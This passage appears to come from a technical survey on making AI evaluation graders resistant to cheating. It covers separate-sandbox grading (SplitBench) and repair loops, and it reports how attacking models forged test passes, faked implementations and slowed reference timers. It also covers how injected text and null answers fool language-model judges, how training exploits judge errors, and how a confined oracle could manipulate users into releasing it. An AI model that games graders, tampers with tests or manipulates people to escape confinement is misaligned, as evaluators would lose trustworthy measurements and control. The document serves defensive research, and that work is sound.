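The candidate's code runs inside the sandbox, so SplitBench assumes that the code may take over everything there, including the adapter. If it does, and sends back a message that all the tests have passed, the trusted grader fails the candidate because the message doesn't contain a value to compare with "ace". To succeed, a forged reply would have to contain "ace" for this expression and the correct results for all the others. If the tests are good, the easiest way to produce those results is to build a working interpreter.

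If the adapter crashes, runs out of time or memory, or returns something unreadable, the candidate fails the test, just as it would for a wrong answer. Only a fault in SplitBench's own infrastructure makes an attempt invalid, and an invalid attempt never counts as a pass. These rules address the failure-handling weakness that none of the six mechanisms in *BenchShield* reduced.

A reply from a compromised sandbox could also attack the program that reads it, just as a submission containing executable code can. SplitBench therefore accepts only a single value in JSON, a plain text format for data. The value must be under a size limit and match a form fixed in advance, which lists the permitted fields and limits the size of each. If the task calls for output files, SplitBench collects and validates those separately. SplitBench also adds the label that identifies the test, which the reply doesn't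 contain. It can do this because it started that test's sandbox and reads from it directly. A compromised adapter therefore can't present the answer to one test as the answer to another.

Even a reply in the correct form can do damage if the trusted grader handles it unsafely. In one converted task, the grader reserved an amount of memory based on a number in the reply, so a candidate that reported a huge number could have exhausted the grading machine's memory. A reviewing agent found the mistake, and the researchers then put a memory limit on every trusted grader.

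SplitBench makes one exception to its rule against trusting reports, for regression tests. Most DeepSWE tasks include these tests, sometimes thousands of them, to check that features the agent wasn't asked to change still work. Converting each test would take a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks accept the pass or fail that the original testing software reports. A candidate can forge these reports to hide that it broke an old feature, though it would still need correct values for the new one.

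### Results on existing benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, keeping the instructions and tests and changing only how the grading runs. They succeeded with 180 of 202 tasks. Coding agents did the work, at a median cost of about $10 per task. One agent rewrote the grading and a second agent reviewed it by searching for ways to break it, and they repeated this until the reviewer approved. The conversions were evidently easy to get wrong, since the reviewer raised objections to 173 of the 180, and in 67 tasks at least one objection concerned security.

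To check whether the converted tasks still gave the same verdicts on ordinary work, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt them honestly, then scored the same files with both SplitBench and the benchmark's native grader. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7 per cent). In five of the 18 disagreements, the native grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the agent had changed the tests to suit its own code or added tests that didn't compile, and the native grader had used them. In the last one, the candidate's behaviour varied from run to run. The agreement rate is slightly too favourable to SplitBench because it omits seven attempts that two faulty conversions failed to grade. The agents also passed similar numbers of tasks under both kinds of grader. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks in two runs under the native graders, and 118 and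 125 under SplitBench.

The researchers also tested each conversion with attacks that the converting agent had written for that task. The native graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks, which shows how easily candidates can manipulate them. SplitBench accepted none, but this result is less informative because the researchers admitted a conversion only if it rejected every attack prepared for it.

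Attacks on the finished conversions provide better evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 tried twice on each task to get a passing verdict without solving the task. In the limited-knowledge attempt, it had the task and a description of SplitBench's design. In the full-knowledge attempt, it also had the adapter and the trusted grader's code, but not the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The others ended as follows.

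| Outcome | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 | 126 |
| Passed without solving the task | 22 | 42 |
| – weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| – answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| – faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| – error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| – flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

With full knowledge, a quarter of the completed attempts succeeded, most of them because of weak tests. One task asks for a program that draws random samples from any suitable probability distribution, but the tests check the sample statistics for only one, the standard normal. The attacker's program ignored the distribution it was given and always sampled from the standard normal. Another task asks for a program that renders an image, and a one-pixel image passed the similarity check. In these cases SplitBench's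 graders worked as intended but applied a weak criterion, like the sorting test that accepted an empty list. Of the 47 candidates that passed because of weak tests at either level of knowledge, 40 also passed when the researchers ran the native graders on them. Reading the grading code helped attackers find such gaps. Of the 34 tasks with weak tests, 20 were exploited only by the attacker with full knowledge.

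The reviewing agent had missed both conversion errors. In one, a comment in the trusted grader's code gave away the answer to a chess problem. The other conversion didn't check the server that the task asks the agent to set up. A person reading the conversions carefully would probably have noticed both.

### Three faked implementations

The three faked implementations show a limit of the design. The adapter has to load the candidate's code to run it, so the code is inside the adapter's process and can take it over. One task was to add moving-window statistics to narwhals, a data-analysis library. The candidate passed the tests' requests on to pandas, another library that already computes them. A second task was to make a library reject certain values that contain line breaks. The candidate left the library unchanged and replaced part of the adapter with code that looked for a line break and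 reported a rejection. In the third task, which concerned network connections, the candidate skipped the tests and wrote the adapter's reply itself. The attacker could work out the expected outcomes, such as an error or a blocked call, from the task description and the grading code, so it didn't need the hidden data.

Houlamy and colleagues don't count these as flaws in SplitBench, because any grader that judges only outputs has the same gap. This is reasonable, but it weakens their claim that code which takes over the sandbox cannot forge a pass. The claim holds only if the correct outputs are hard to obtain except in the intended way. A test that expects a long list of evaluated expressions meets this condition better than one whose correct answer is always "rejected".

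Faked implementations are also hard to distinguish from weak tests. In two DeepSWE tasks, the candidate handled programs that used the new feature by sending them to a compiler already installed in the environment, much as the narwhals candidate relied on pandas. The researchers classified both cases as weak tests.

The native graders rejected all three faked implementations, but only because the attacker had designed them to take over SplitBench's adapter. Taking over a native grader's test program is easier, since the candidate's code can then report a pass without producing any correct values. A smaller set of attacks on the native graders supports this. The model's safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts, but of the 96 that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71.

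The attacker found no flaws in SplitBench, but this result covers only the attacks that the researchers allowed. They told the attacker not to try to escape its container, raise its privileges or attack the components that control network access, because the model's safeguards would otherwise have stopped it. They reviewed the code for those parts themselves. The attacker was also the same model that had written and reviewed the conversions, so it may have overlooked flaws it had already missed.

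### A clean sandbox with repeated repairs

Zeng and colleagues kept the grading decision inside the clean sandbox and tried to make the tests harder to cheat. For each task, they ran a known solution in a disposable sandbox and recorded which files it changed to get a list of files to copy into the grader's sandbox. The first version of the list was broad and usually included the agent's whole working folder.

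They then ran a loop of up to 15 rounds with a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna. One copy of the model, the hacker, could read the test code and tried to pass without solving the task. When it succeeded, a second copy, the fixer, changed the tests or shortened the list of files. The researchers accepted a repair only if it passed a review, still let earlier legitimate solutions pass, and allowed a fresh copy of the model to solve the task honestly. Without these checks, the repaired graders blocked slightly more attacks but also rejected much more honest work. Only 71 per cent of honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 passed without the checks, compared with 91 per cent with them.

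Stronger models then attacked the results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. The table shows how often Opus 5 succeeded.

| State of the grader | Attacker had no help | Attacker knew published methods | Attacker could read the test code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in a shared sandbox | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Clean sandbox only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
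| Clean sandbox after the repair loop | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The clean sandbox was very effective against published methods of attack. The researchers gave the attacker eight of these methods, most of which replace or intercept a program that the grader will call. Such replacements generally stay behind when only the listed files move to the clean sandbox. But an attacker that can read the test code can instead design a submission that misleads those particular tests, and the submission will move with the other files. The clean sandbox reduced the success rate of such attacks by only three percentage points. For another attacker, GPT-5.6-Sol, the rate rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

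Repairs don't work well without separation either. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same loop in a shared sandbox, Opus 5 still succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts with published methods and 93 per cent with the test code. An earlier version of the loop, by Zhong, Segal and colleagues, also had no separation step. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, it reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with published attacks only from 50 to 39 per cent. The list of files mattered too. When the fixer could change the tests but not the list, Opus 5 succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts with the test code.

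In one task, the agent had to correct a calculation in Astropy, an astronomy library. After grading moved to a clean sandbox, the sandbox still received the whole project folder, so a candidate solution could include its own version of the tests. The fixer limited the transfer to the one file that needed changing and added the grader's own tests. The hacker then disabled the function that those tests used to compare results. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the hacker overwrote that too. Later attacks invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early. In the end, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts against the repaired grader.

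Most of these repairs were needed because the comparison ran in the same process as the code under test. SplitBench avoids those attacks by moving the comparison out of that process. But it keeps every weak test it inherits, because its conversion rules forbid changing what the tests check. The loop can strengthen such tests, so evaluators could use both methods, first moving the comparison and then repairing the tests.

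The 63.1 per cent success rate that remained after the repair loop isn't directly comparable with SplitBench's 25 per cent. Attackers in the first study could read the full test code, including any expected answers written into it, while SplitBench's attackers never saw the expected answers. The 63.1 per cent figure also comes entirely from Terminal-Bench tasks, which make up only 68 of SplitBench's 180 and have much weaker tests than the other 112, which come from DeepSWE. Attacks exploited weak tests in 29 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks, but in only five of the DeepSWE tasks. The attacking models also differed, and safeguards removed some of SplitBench's attempts from the count. A fair comparison would need the same attacker, with the same information, to try both designs on the same tasks.

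### The strength of a sandbox and the rules for crossing it

A sandbox combines a mechanism that enforces boundaries with a policy that determines what may cross them. The mechanism can be a container or, for stronger isolation, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The policy covers which files the grader copies, which websites the agent can reach, and what kind of reply the trusted grader accepts.

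Houlamy and colleagues argue that a stronger sandbox, which people often ask for after reports of cheating, would not have stopped most of the known attacks on graders, because those attacks use access that the benchmark itself grants. In one attack, the configuration file that rewrites test results is part of the agent's submission, which the grader is supposed to copy. In another, the agent uses ordinary permission to write files to replace the compiled C program with a Python program. A virtual machine would enforce the same access policy more reliably, but it would not stop either attack. Results from Terminal-Bench support this argument. Moving the tests to a new container barely affected attackers who could read the test code, while shortening the list of files passed into that container contributed to the later improvement.

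A good policy works only if the mechanism that enforces it holds. SplitBench runs on ordinary containers, so a candidate that exploited a kernel fault could get past every boundary SplitBench sets. The researchers assume that this won't happen, and note that a stronger mechanism could replace the containers without changing the design.

The policy on network access is harder to write than the policy on files. In SplitBench, an agent can reach only the websites on a list for its task, plus the company that provides its language model. A relay forwards the agent's requests to that company and attaches the password, so the agent never holds it. By default, the relay forwards only requests to run the model, because the company's other services could defeat the policy. File storage on a shared account could carry messages from one attempt to the next, and a web search run by the company would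 bypass the list of permitted sites. For the listed sites, however, SplitBench detects only which site the agent contacts, not what it does there, so the policy can only approximate the set of operations a task needs. For example, if a task allows a site that hosts software packages, the agent may also find a published solution there.

### Tasks that separate graders cannot handle

A separate grader judges only what crosses the boundary. Houlamy and colleagues excluded 14 Terminal-Bench tasks because of this design, and the remaining eight exclusions had practical causes such as size. SplitBench can't grade tasks with any of the following features:

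- The result is a running service, because only files cross from the agent's environment.
- The result depends on special system privileges, or on who owns a file and who may read it, because the copy doesn't preserve these.
- The candidate has to meet a speed target, because it controls the environment in which it runs and could falsify the time.
- The candidate needs a network connection during grading.
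- The grader has to act on the environment during the test, for example by changing the clock or interrupting a program.
- Success depends on effects other than the outputs, on how the program reached its answer, or on a pattern across several separate runs.

Agents that operate a web browser or a desktop pose a similar problem, because many of their tasks involve changing a running system rather than producing a file.

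Speed targets are common but difficult, as work on KernelBench shows. KernelBench asks for programs that run calculations on graphics processors faster than a reference program. Its score is the reference program's running time divided by the candidate's, so a candidate can raise it by slowing down the reference. In one experiment by Zhong, Segal and colleagues, an attacker that could read the test code did this and obtained a reported speed-up of more than 93,000 times. Zeng and colleagues moved the grader and the clock out of the candidate's reach. Opus 5 then succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of attempts when it couldn't read the test code, but in 92.5 per cent when it could, and in 81 per cent after the repair loop.

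Many of the remaining attacks worked because the grader has to run a program repeatedly to time it. In one task, the candidate computed correct results when the grader was checking them and returned zeros when the grader was measuring speed. After the fixer made the grader check every timed result, the candidate computed the answer once and returned the stored copy each time. The fixer then had to supply a new input for every run.

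Running graders in a clean sandbox is becoming common, but reaching the verdict outside that sandbox is still rare. Harbor (2026), the software that runs Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE tasks, added an optional separate sandbox for grading in May 2026. Terminal-Bench adopted separate containers in version 3.0, which also lets its maintainers correct a faulty test and regrade stored work without running the agents again. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also keeps research agents and grading in different containers, and *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the evaluator from the agents in a system that generates many candidate solutions and builds on the best. In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed a tool that runs submitted code under an unprivileged account inside the grading container, and Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it. This falls between a clean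 sandbox and an outside verdict, because the expected answers stay in the same container as the submitted code, protected by file permissions. Some new benchmarks still grade in the agent's own container. One is *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), which uses an AI grader that reads the agent's transcript, runs its code and sometimes opens the finished application in a browser. To compensate, the benchmark copies in the grading criteria only after the agent has finished, blocks nearly all network access and records signs of tampering.

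## Scoring outputs without running them

Clean sandboxes and outside verdicts limit what a candidate's code can do during a test, but the grader still has to run that code. For some tasks, the grader can instead score each candidate program or plan by reading it, and nobody runs the program or carries out the plan until selection is complete.

### Passive and active checks

A passive check reads a candidate's files, and an active check runs them. Houlamy and colleagues, who use these terms, illustrate passive checks with a chess task from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. SplitBench reads the file up to a size limit and compares the moves with the expected ones. It doesn't run any program the agent used to find its moves. The task of extending the ABS interpreter needs an active check because its tests check the values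 that the modified interpreter returns.

Many of the attacks described so far work only while the candidate's code is running. These include searching the grader's memory for the expected verdict and taking over the adapter that reports results. Passive checks prevent such attacks. They also protect the other candidates, since a file that never runs can't delete the target files that later scores depend on.

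Some file formats can contain executable code, so whether a file is inert depends on the software that opens it. A passive check therefore needs a format that holds only data and a reader that only parses it. If the comparison is also deterministic, as in SplitBench, anyone with the file can repeat the grading and get the same verdict.

Graders can also read programs, which sometimes reveals more than running them. Gabor and colleagues reproduce part of a program by Claude Code that solves small inputs by brute force and prints 0 for all larger ones because, according to a comment in the code, most large tests probably have the answer 0. A test exposes this shortcut only if it uses a large input with a nonzero answer, but anyone who reads the code can see it. The model judge that did well in their experiment saw only the problem and the submitted program.

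However, Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. A grader that reads programs, like one that tests them, will therefore sometimes be wrong or reach no verdict, unless the producer must also supply a proof.

### How much an input can steer its reader

Reading and running are less distinct than they seem. A Python program is text, and running it means that the Python interpreter reads the text and does what it describes. Every grader is an interpreter in this broad sense, because what it does depends on what it reads. An inert candidate can't cause arbitrary actions, but it still influences the grader that reads it. The table orders graders by how much influence they allow.

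| Grader | What it does with a candidate | What the candidate can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | Checks whether it equals a stored answer | Only whether it matches |
| Parser | Splits it into parts by fixed rules | Which rules apply, and how much time and memory they use |
| Learned scoring model | Passes it through a neural network that returns a number | The number, through any feature of the text, including ones that nobody intended to reward |
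| Language model reading free text | Interprets it and reaches a verdict | Also how the model understands its task, through instructions, arguments and false claims |
| Human reader | Reads it, and may check facts or ask others | Also the reader's beliefs and standards, which carry over to later candidates |

In the simplest cases, a candidate has few ways to do damage. It can exhaust the grader's memory, as in one SplitBench task, but a memory limit contains that problem.

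A simple grader can still apply a weak criterion. In another Terminal-Bench task, an agent must count the tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a dataset and write the total to a file. The original test checks only whether the expected number appears somewhere in the file. When Houlamy and colleagues attacked their converted tasks, one candidate passed with a file that contained every number below ten million. The grader executed nothing, its own files stayed intact, and it applied its usual test. A test that required exactly one number would have rejected the file, as would a tight size limit, because ten million numbers on separate lines take up about 79 megabytes.

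### Language models as judges

Many tasks have no single correct answer to compare outputs with, so AI developers often use language models as judges. A judge receives the task, one or more candidate outputs and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a verdict or a score. It receives these inputs as one stretch of text and has to work out which parts come from the evaluator and which belong to a candidate output.

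Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested this with "null models" that give the same answer to every question. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Constant answers containing self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1 per cent of comparisons. An answer that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt won 76.8 per cent, after the benchmark's correction for length. An automated search for a better opening raised this to 86.5 per cent. The best verified system at the time scored 57.5 per cent. The successful answer replaced the intended comparison with a different one, so it had changed the part of the grader's state that specifies what to compare.

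Some judges accept worthless answers even without such imitation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this when a training run collapsed and the model produced only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". Its judge marked these as correct, even though it had the right answer for comparison. The researchers then gave ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often selected judges accepted them, and its last column gives the highest acceptance rate for any combination of response and question set.

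| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained for grading | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B, retrained by the researchers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These responses contain no instructions or arguments, so they expose a weak criterion but don't amount to tampering. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, traces one weakness of judges to their tendency to solve the question themselves instead of assessing the candidate, and notes that this is more pronounced in larger models. Zhao and colleagues' experiments fit that explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate on school arithmetic problems fell from 87.6 per cent to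 zero. On more open questions, it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined fairly low error rates with good judgement on ordinary answers, but error rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Letting a judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was an unreliable defence. It reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent. Retraining worked much better. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judge, Master-RM, accepted almost none of the ten responses, though none were in its training data. It also agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers.

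Newer judges resist open attempts to influence them. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) took 300 pairs of responses and added a note to the worse one in each, claiming it had been verified as correct. Every judge had instructions to ignore claims about grading. The note reversed 0.4 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's correct verdicts, and between 1.1 and 2.3 per cent of those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku's accuracy on one set rose from 74.6 to 88.1 per cent, which suggests that the note counted against the response. The note reversed 77.3 per cent of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model.

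The study also covered 14 decision models, a recent kind of learned scoring model that answers fixed questions about a text with probabilities and writes no text. The same note reversed between 0 and 49 per cent of their correct verdicts, depending on the model. A grader's place in the order above therefore does not reliably predict how easily a candidate can mislead it, so evaluators have to test each model.

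Style can sway even the strongest judges. Subramanian used answers from an earlier benchmark that researchers had rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone. Two models with extended reasoning had checked that most of the rewrites kept the original content. When the better of two answers was rewritten this way, the judges that write text changed between 58 and 91 per cent of their verdicts. Fake citations changed about 30 per cent of verdicts, even for Opus 5.5. Tone and citations are harder for a judge to learn to disregard than a note addressed to the grader, because honest answers don't contain such notes, but every answer has a tone and many good ones have citations.

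The note was also fixed in advance, and an attacker who can query the judge and adjust the text may do better. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested older judges with attacks that included an adaptive search. The attacks succeeded 25 to 46 per cent of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and more than 70 per cent against two Gemma models. Filters for suspicious text blocked some attacks, and combining filters blocked more, but a substantial share still got through.

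If a judge compares two responses at once, each response is part of the context in which the judge reads the other. The grader's state then differs between candidates, which makes selection impure even without an attack. In Subramanian's tests on one benchmark, swapping the order of the two responses changed 29.3 per cent of Haiku's verdicts, 9.7 per cent of those of GPT-5.6 without reasoning, and at most 2.6 per cent for the judges that reasoned first. Scoring each response in a separate request removes this influence.

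Evaluators can narrow the judge's task further by supplying a reference answer and asking only whether the response agrees with it. In a test of choosing the best of 16 responses, the decision models using this method picked a correct one for 87 to 93 per cent of prompts. GPT-5.6 did so for 74 per cent when it scored the responses without a reference or reasoning. Because the judge's task becomes close to an exact comparison, the method helps only with questions that have one correct answer.

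### Optimising against a judge

A judge that rarely makes mistakes may work for choosing among a few candidates but fail when a producer trains on its scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as J = r + B + ε, where r is the true quality, B is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and ε is random noise. Averaging several scores reduces ε but leaves B unchanged, so a producer that learns from the scores can still raise J by raising B.

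In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show how to predict which of a judge's mistakes a model will exploit first. If a training step contains N responses, the model gives a particular worthless response with probability p, and the judge accepts it with probability f, then the expected number of rewarded copies is N × p × f, which they call the exposure. They trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven judges. In most runs, they had first fine-tuned the model to produce 14 kinds of worthless response occasionally. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the kind the judge accepted most often in only six.

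The fine-tuning was necessary because only 19 of the model's 174,760 earlier responses belonged to any of the 14 kinds. At that rate, about one set of 16 candidates in 575 would contain such a response, so these responses would seldom affect which candidate was chosen. They matter more in training, where rewarding one makes others more likely. In four runs that blocked one kind by rule, the model learned to exploit a different kind each time.

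A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not show how exploitable it was. On hard problems, the model in all three runs exploited a judge with 97.9 per cent accuracy, but in only one of three runs did it exploit a judge with 93.3 per cent accuracy. The model never exploited xVerify, which accepted each kind of worthless response on at most 0.4 per cent of problems.

Exploitation is harder to recognise in tasks without a correct answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240. GPT-4o-mini's score then kept rising, to 72 per cent, while Sonnet's fell from a peak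 of 31.2 per cent. On the science questions, Sonnet's score fell by 22 points. Sonnet may have its own biases, but a constant bias can't explain why its score fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

As a defence, the researchers left out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut would earn a reward every time. For their largest model on the science questions, Sonnet's average score late in training was 57.4 per cent with about half of the criteria left out and 50.4 per cent without the defence. The defence reduced the decline but did not prevent it, as the score still fell 16 points from its peak.

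Similar problems arise when developers revise an agent automatically and keep the versions that a judge prefers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a meaningless change that raised an agent's score by matching the judge's phrasing. The agent had broken no rules and used no tools. The judge's developers had tuned it on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time, but it agreed only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 repositories.

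Evaluators can protect a judge by keeping its scores out of training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a grader that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with its training goal. Yang and colleagues used Sonnet this way, as an occasional check. The protection weakens if developers then choose among many training runs by the held-out judge's score, because they are selecting for that judge's mistakes as well.

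### Human readers as graders

People can investigate a candidate in ways that a fixed judge can't, but a text can also change what they believe. A proposal might contain an explicit argument for its own merits, or omit facts that count against it. Readers can notice and discount the argument, but they may have no way to notice the omission.

Reading can also change a grader's standards. Suppose the third of 16 proposals argues that cost matters more than safety and persuades the grader. The grader then judges the remaining 13 by a different standard from the first two, so selection is impure.

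Evaluators can have several readers score the proposals in different orders, so that no proposal always comes after the persuasive one. This spreads the effect across the proposals but doesn't remove it.

Accepting a broken program is a mistake, though changing one's mind isn't necessarily one. Graders can often check a claim, and they usually read a fixed text instead of talking with a system that adapts to their replies. But choosing the candidate that a reader rates highest also favours the one that best persuades that reader.

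### Why a strong search may favour overrated plans

Some AI alignment researchers have developed a general argument against systems that search for whichever plan an evaluator will rate highest. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a plan to reduce accidents in its warehouses. An evaluator, either a person or a model, reads each plan and predicts how many accidents it would prevent. The argument has four premises:

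1. The set of possible plans is enormous, because a plan can have many steps and each step many options.
2. Any evaluator that people can build makes mistakes, and a set this large contains plans that it greatly overrates. One plan might discourage workers from reporting accidents in a way that the evaluator overlooks. Another might include a false but convincing argument.
3. A search that ranks plans by their ratings can't tell a rating that reflects merit from one that reflects a mistake.
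4. The largest mistakes raise a plan's rating by more than real merit could.

So a strong enough search will choose an overrated plan. This would happen even if the evaluator were a mathematical function that no plan could alter, so isolating it wouldn't help. A simple goal doesn't avoid the problem either, since a plan could mislead an evaluator even about whether a robot has picked five flowers.

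The risk of choosing a harmful plan depends on how common the evaluator's severe mistakes are compared with the number of plans the search considers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that the quality of plans follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator rates every plan correctly except for one in 10,000, which is harmful but gets a rating of 10. If the company chooses from 16 plans, the risk of choosing a harmful one is 0.16 per cent, and the chosen plan otherwise has an average quality of about 1.8. With 1,000 plans, the average quality rises to about 3.2, but the risk rises to 9.5 per cent. With 100,000 plans, the company almost always chooses a harmful one.

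A common objection is that judging a plan is easier than producing one, so evaluators can keep up with planners. Defenders of the argument reply that this holds for plans written in good faith, but may fail when the planner knows how the evaluator works and is looking for its mistakes. The experiments with language-model judges partly support both sides. Newer judges almost always ignore a note that misleads smaller ones, but an angry tone still changes most of their verdicts.

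The company could also correct for overrating by discounting very high ratings. In the example, almost no honest plan would score above 6, so a rating of 10 would be suspicious. This works if the company knows how the evaluator's mistakes are distributed. If its estimate is wrong for some kinds of plan, a wide search will tend to find those plans.

The company could also search less hard, by taking plans of the kind that experienced safety managers write and choosing at random from the 1 per cent with the highest ratings. This makes any particular plan at most 100 times as likely as it was among the managers' plans. If one in a million of those plans would be disastrous, the risk is at most one in 10,000, however badly the evaluator overrates them. But the company gives up plans better than any the managers would write. The guarantee also depends on where the plans come from, because an AI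 system that already aims for high ratings might produce disastrous plans much more often than the managers do.

The argument is much weaker when the planner has few options. An evaluator can carefully examine each of ten permitted actions, but not every possible three-paragraph plan. If the evaluator accepts only plans that people have approved in advance, the planner has nothing to exploit, but the company learns of no new plans.

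Supporters of the argument generally recommend an AI planner that aims to reduce accidents and uses ratings only as a rough guide, because it has no reason to look for plans that mislead its own evaluation. Critics respond that a planner sometimes has neither good examples to imitate nor true outcomes to learn from, and must then optimise some learned estimate. The recommended planner may propose overrated plans less often, but anyone who picks its highest-rated plan will still favour any overrated ones it does propose.

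### When the chosen output takes effect

Scoring candidates without running them protects the measurement only until the grader picks one. The programmer then runs the winning program, and the company carries out the winning plan. Any harm the grader failed to foresee happens at that point, and if none of the checks ran the program, nobody has yet seen what it does.

The programmer can run the winning program in a sandbox first. This adds an active check, which exposes the grader to the risks of running code and shows only how the program behaves in the sandbox. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently in their test environment, and a program can do the same if it detects the sandbox or waits for a certain date.

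Text intended for people may never be inert in this sense. An essay takes effect when someone reads it, so it can influence a human grader during scoring. A plan for a company is inert on paper, but it usually can't be run in a sandbox. The company can try it in one warehouse first, but a short trial won't reveal effects that take years to develop or appear only at full scale.

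## Oracles that choose from a fixed list of answers

An oracle is hard to confine because its answers must leave the sandbox to be useful. Suppose a company that wants fewer warehouse accidents runs an oracle on a sealed computer and asks it for advice. Even if nothing else gets out, the advice could persuade a manager to connect the computer to the internet. It could also lead the company to build something that serves the oracle's goals instead of the company's. Researchers have studied this problem since at least 2012.

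In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and a co-author proposed two oracle designs meant to be safe even if the oracle is far more intelligent than its users. A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a short list. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

### How a list removes the incentive to manipulate

A simple model shows what the list is for. Suppose an oracle gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each answer, and always gives the answer with the highest expected reward. R(o) is the reward that answer o earns if the oracle stays confined, and q(o) is the probability that reading o leads someone to release it. A released oracle could seize control of its own reward and set it to 1. The expected reward for answer o is then

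(1 − q(o)) × R(o) + q(o) × 1.

If an honest answer earns 0.8 and carries no chance of release, its expected reward is 0.8. A worthless but persuasive text might earn nothing as an answer but have a 90 per cent chance of getting the oracle released. If release brings a reward of 1, that text has an expected reward of 0.9, so the oracle would choose it. The danger grows with capability, because a more intelligent oracle would be better at finding such texts.

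With a low-bandwidth oracle, the users write a list L of permitted answers in advance, and the oracle can only name an item on it. If q(o) is zero for every item, the expected reward is R(o), and the oracle does best by giving the answer the users will rate highest. A more intelligent oracle can better predict which answer that is, but it still can't add to the list, so the design is supposed to work at any level of intelligence, provided the oracle has no other way to affect the world, such as a side channel.

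The users also need a reward that they can calculate without knowing the right answer beforehand. They might ask which of five stocks will rise the most over the next year, then wait a year and rank all five. If r(o) is the rank of the stock the oracle chose and |L| is the length of the list, the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

The best stock earns (5 − 1) / 4 = 1, and the others earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A random choice would earn 0.5 on average. The formula favors the stock with the best expected rank, which isn't always the one most likely to come first. A stock that is equally likely to come first or last has an expected reward of 0.5, so the oracle would choose one that is sure to come second over it.

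Ranking every item can be expensive. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered prizes for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle, describes a cheaper method for choosing among a million research projects. The users fund the project the oracle names and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its choice does better. A project with rank r beats a share (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1) of the others, so the expected reward is the same as in the formula.

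A closely related design, the confirmed selective oracle, chooses one of 1,000 stocks. A year later its users enter the stock's rank, and the oracle's only goal is to make that number as small as possible. Its designers therefore don't have to define truth or accuracy. But the goal is dangerous in itself, because an oracle that escaped could enter the number 1 itself. The design requires strict physical confinement, no clarifying questions from the oracle, very little observation of it, and a perfect reset before each new question.

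### Safe items on the list

The model assumes that every item on the list is safe. Mistakes about this are dangerous because the oracle chooses which item to give. If one item in 1,000 would lead to the oracle's release, a random choice would pick it 0.1 per cent of the time, but an oracle that expects to gain from release would pick it every time.

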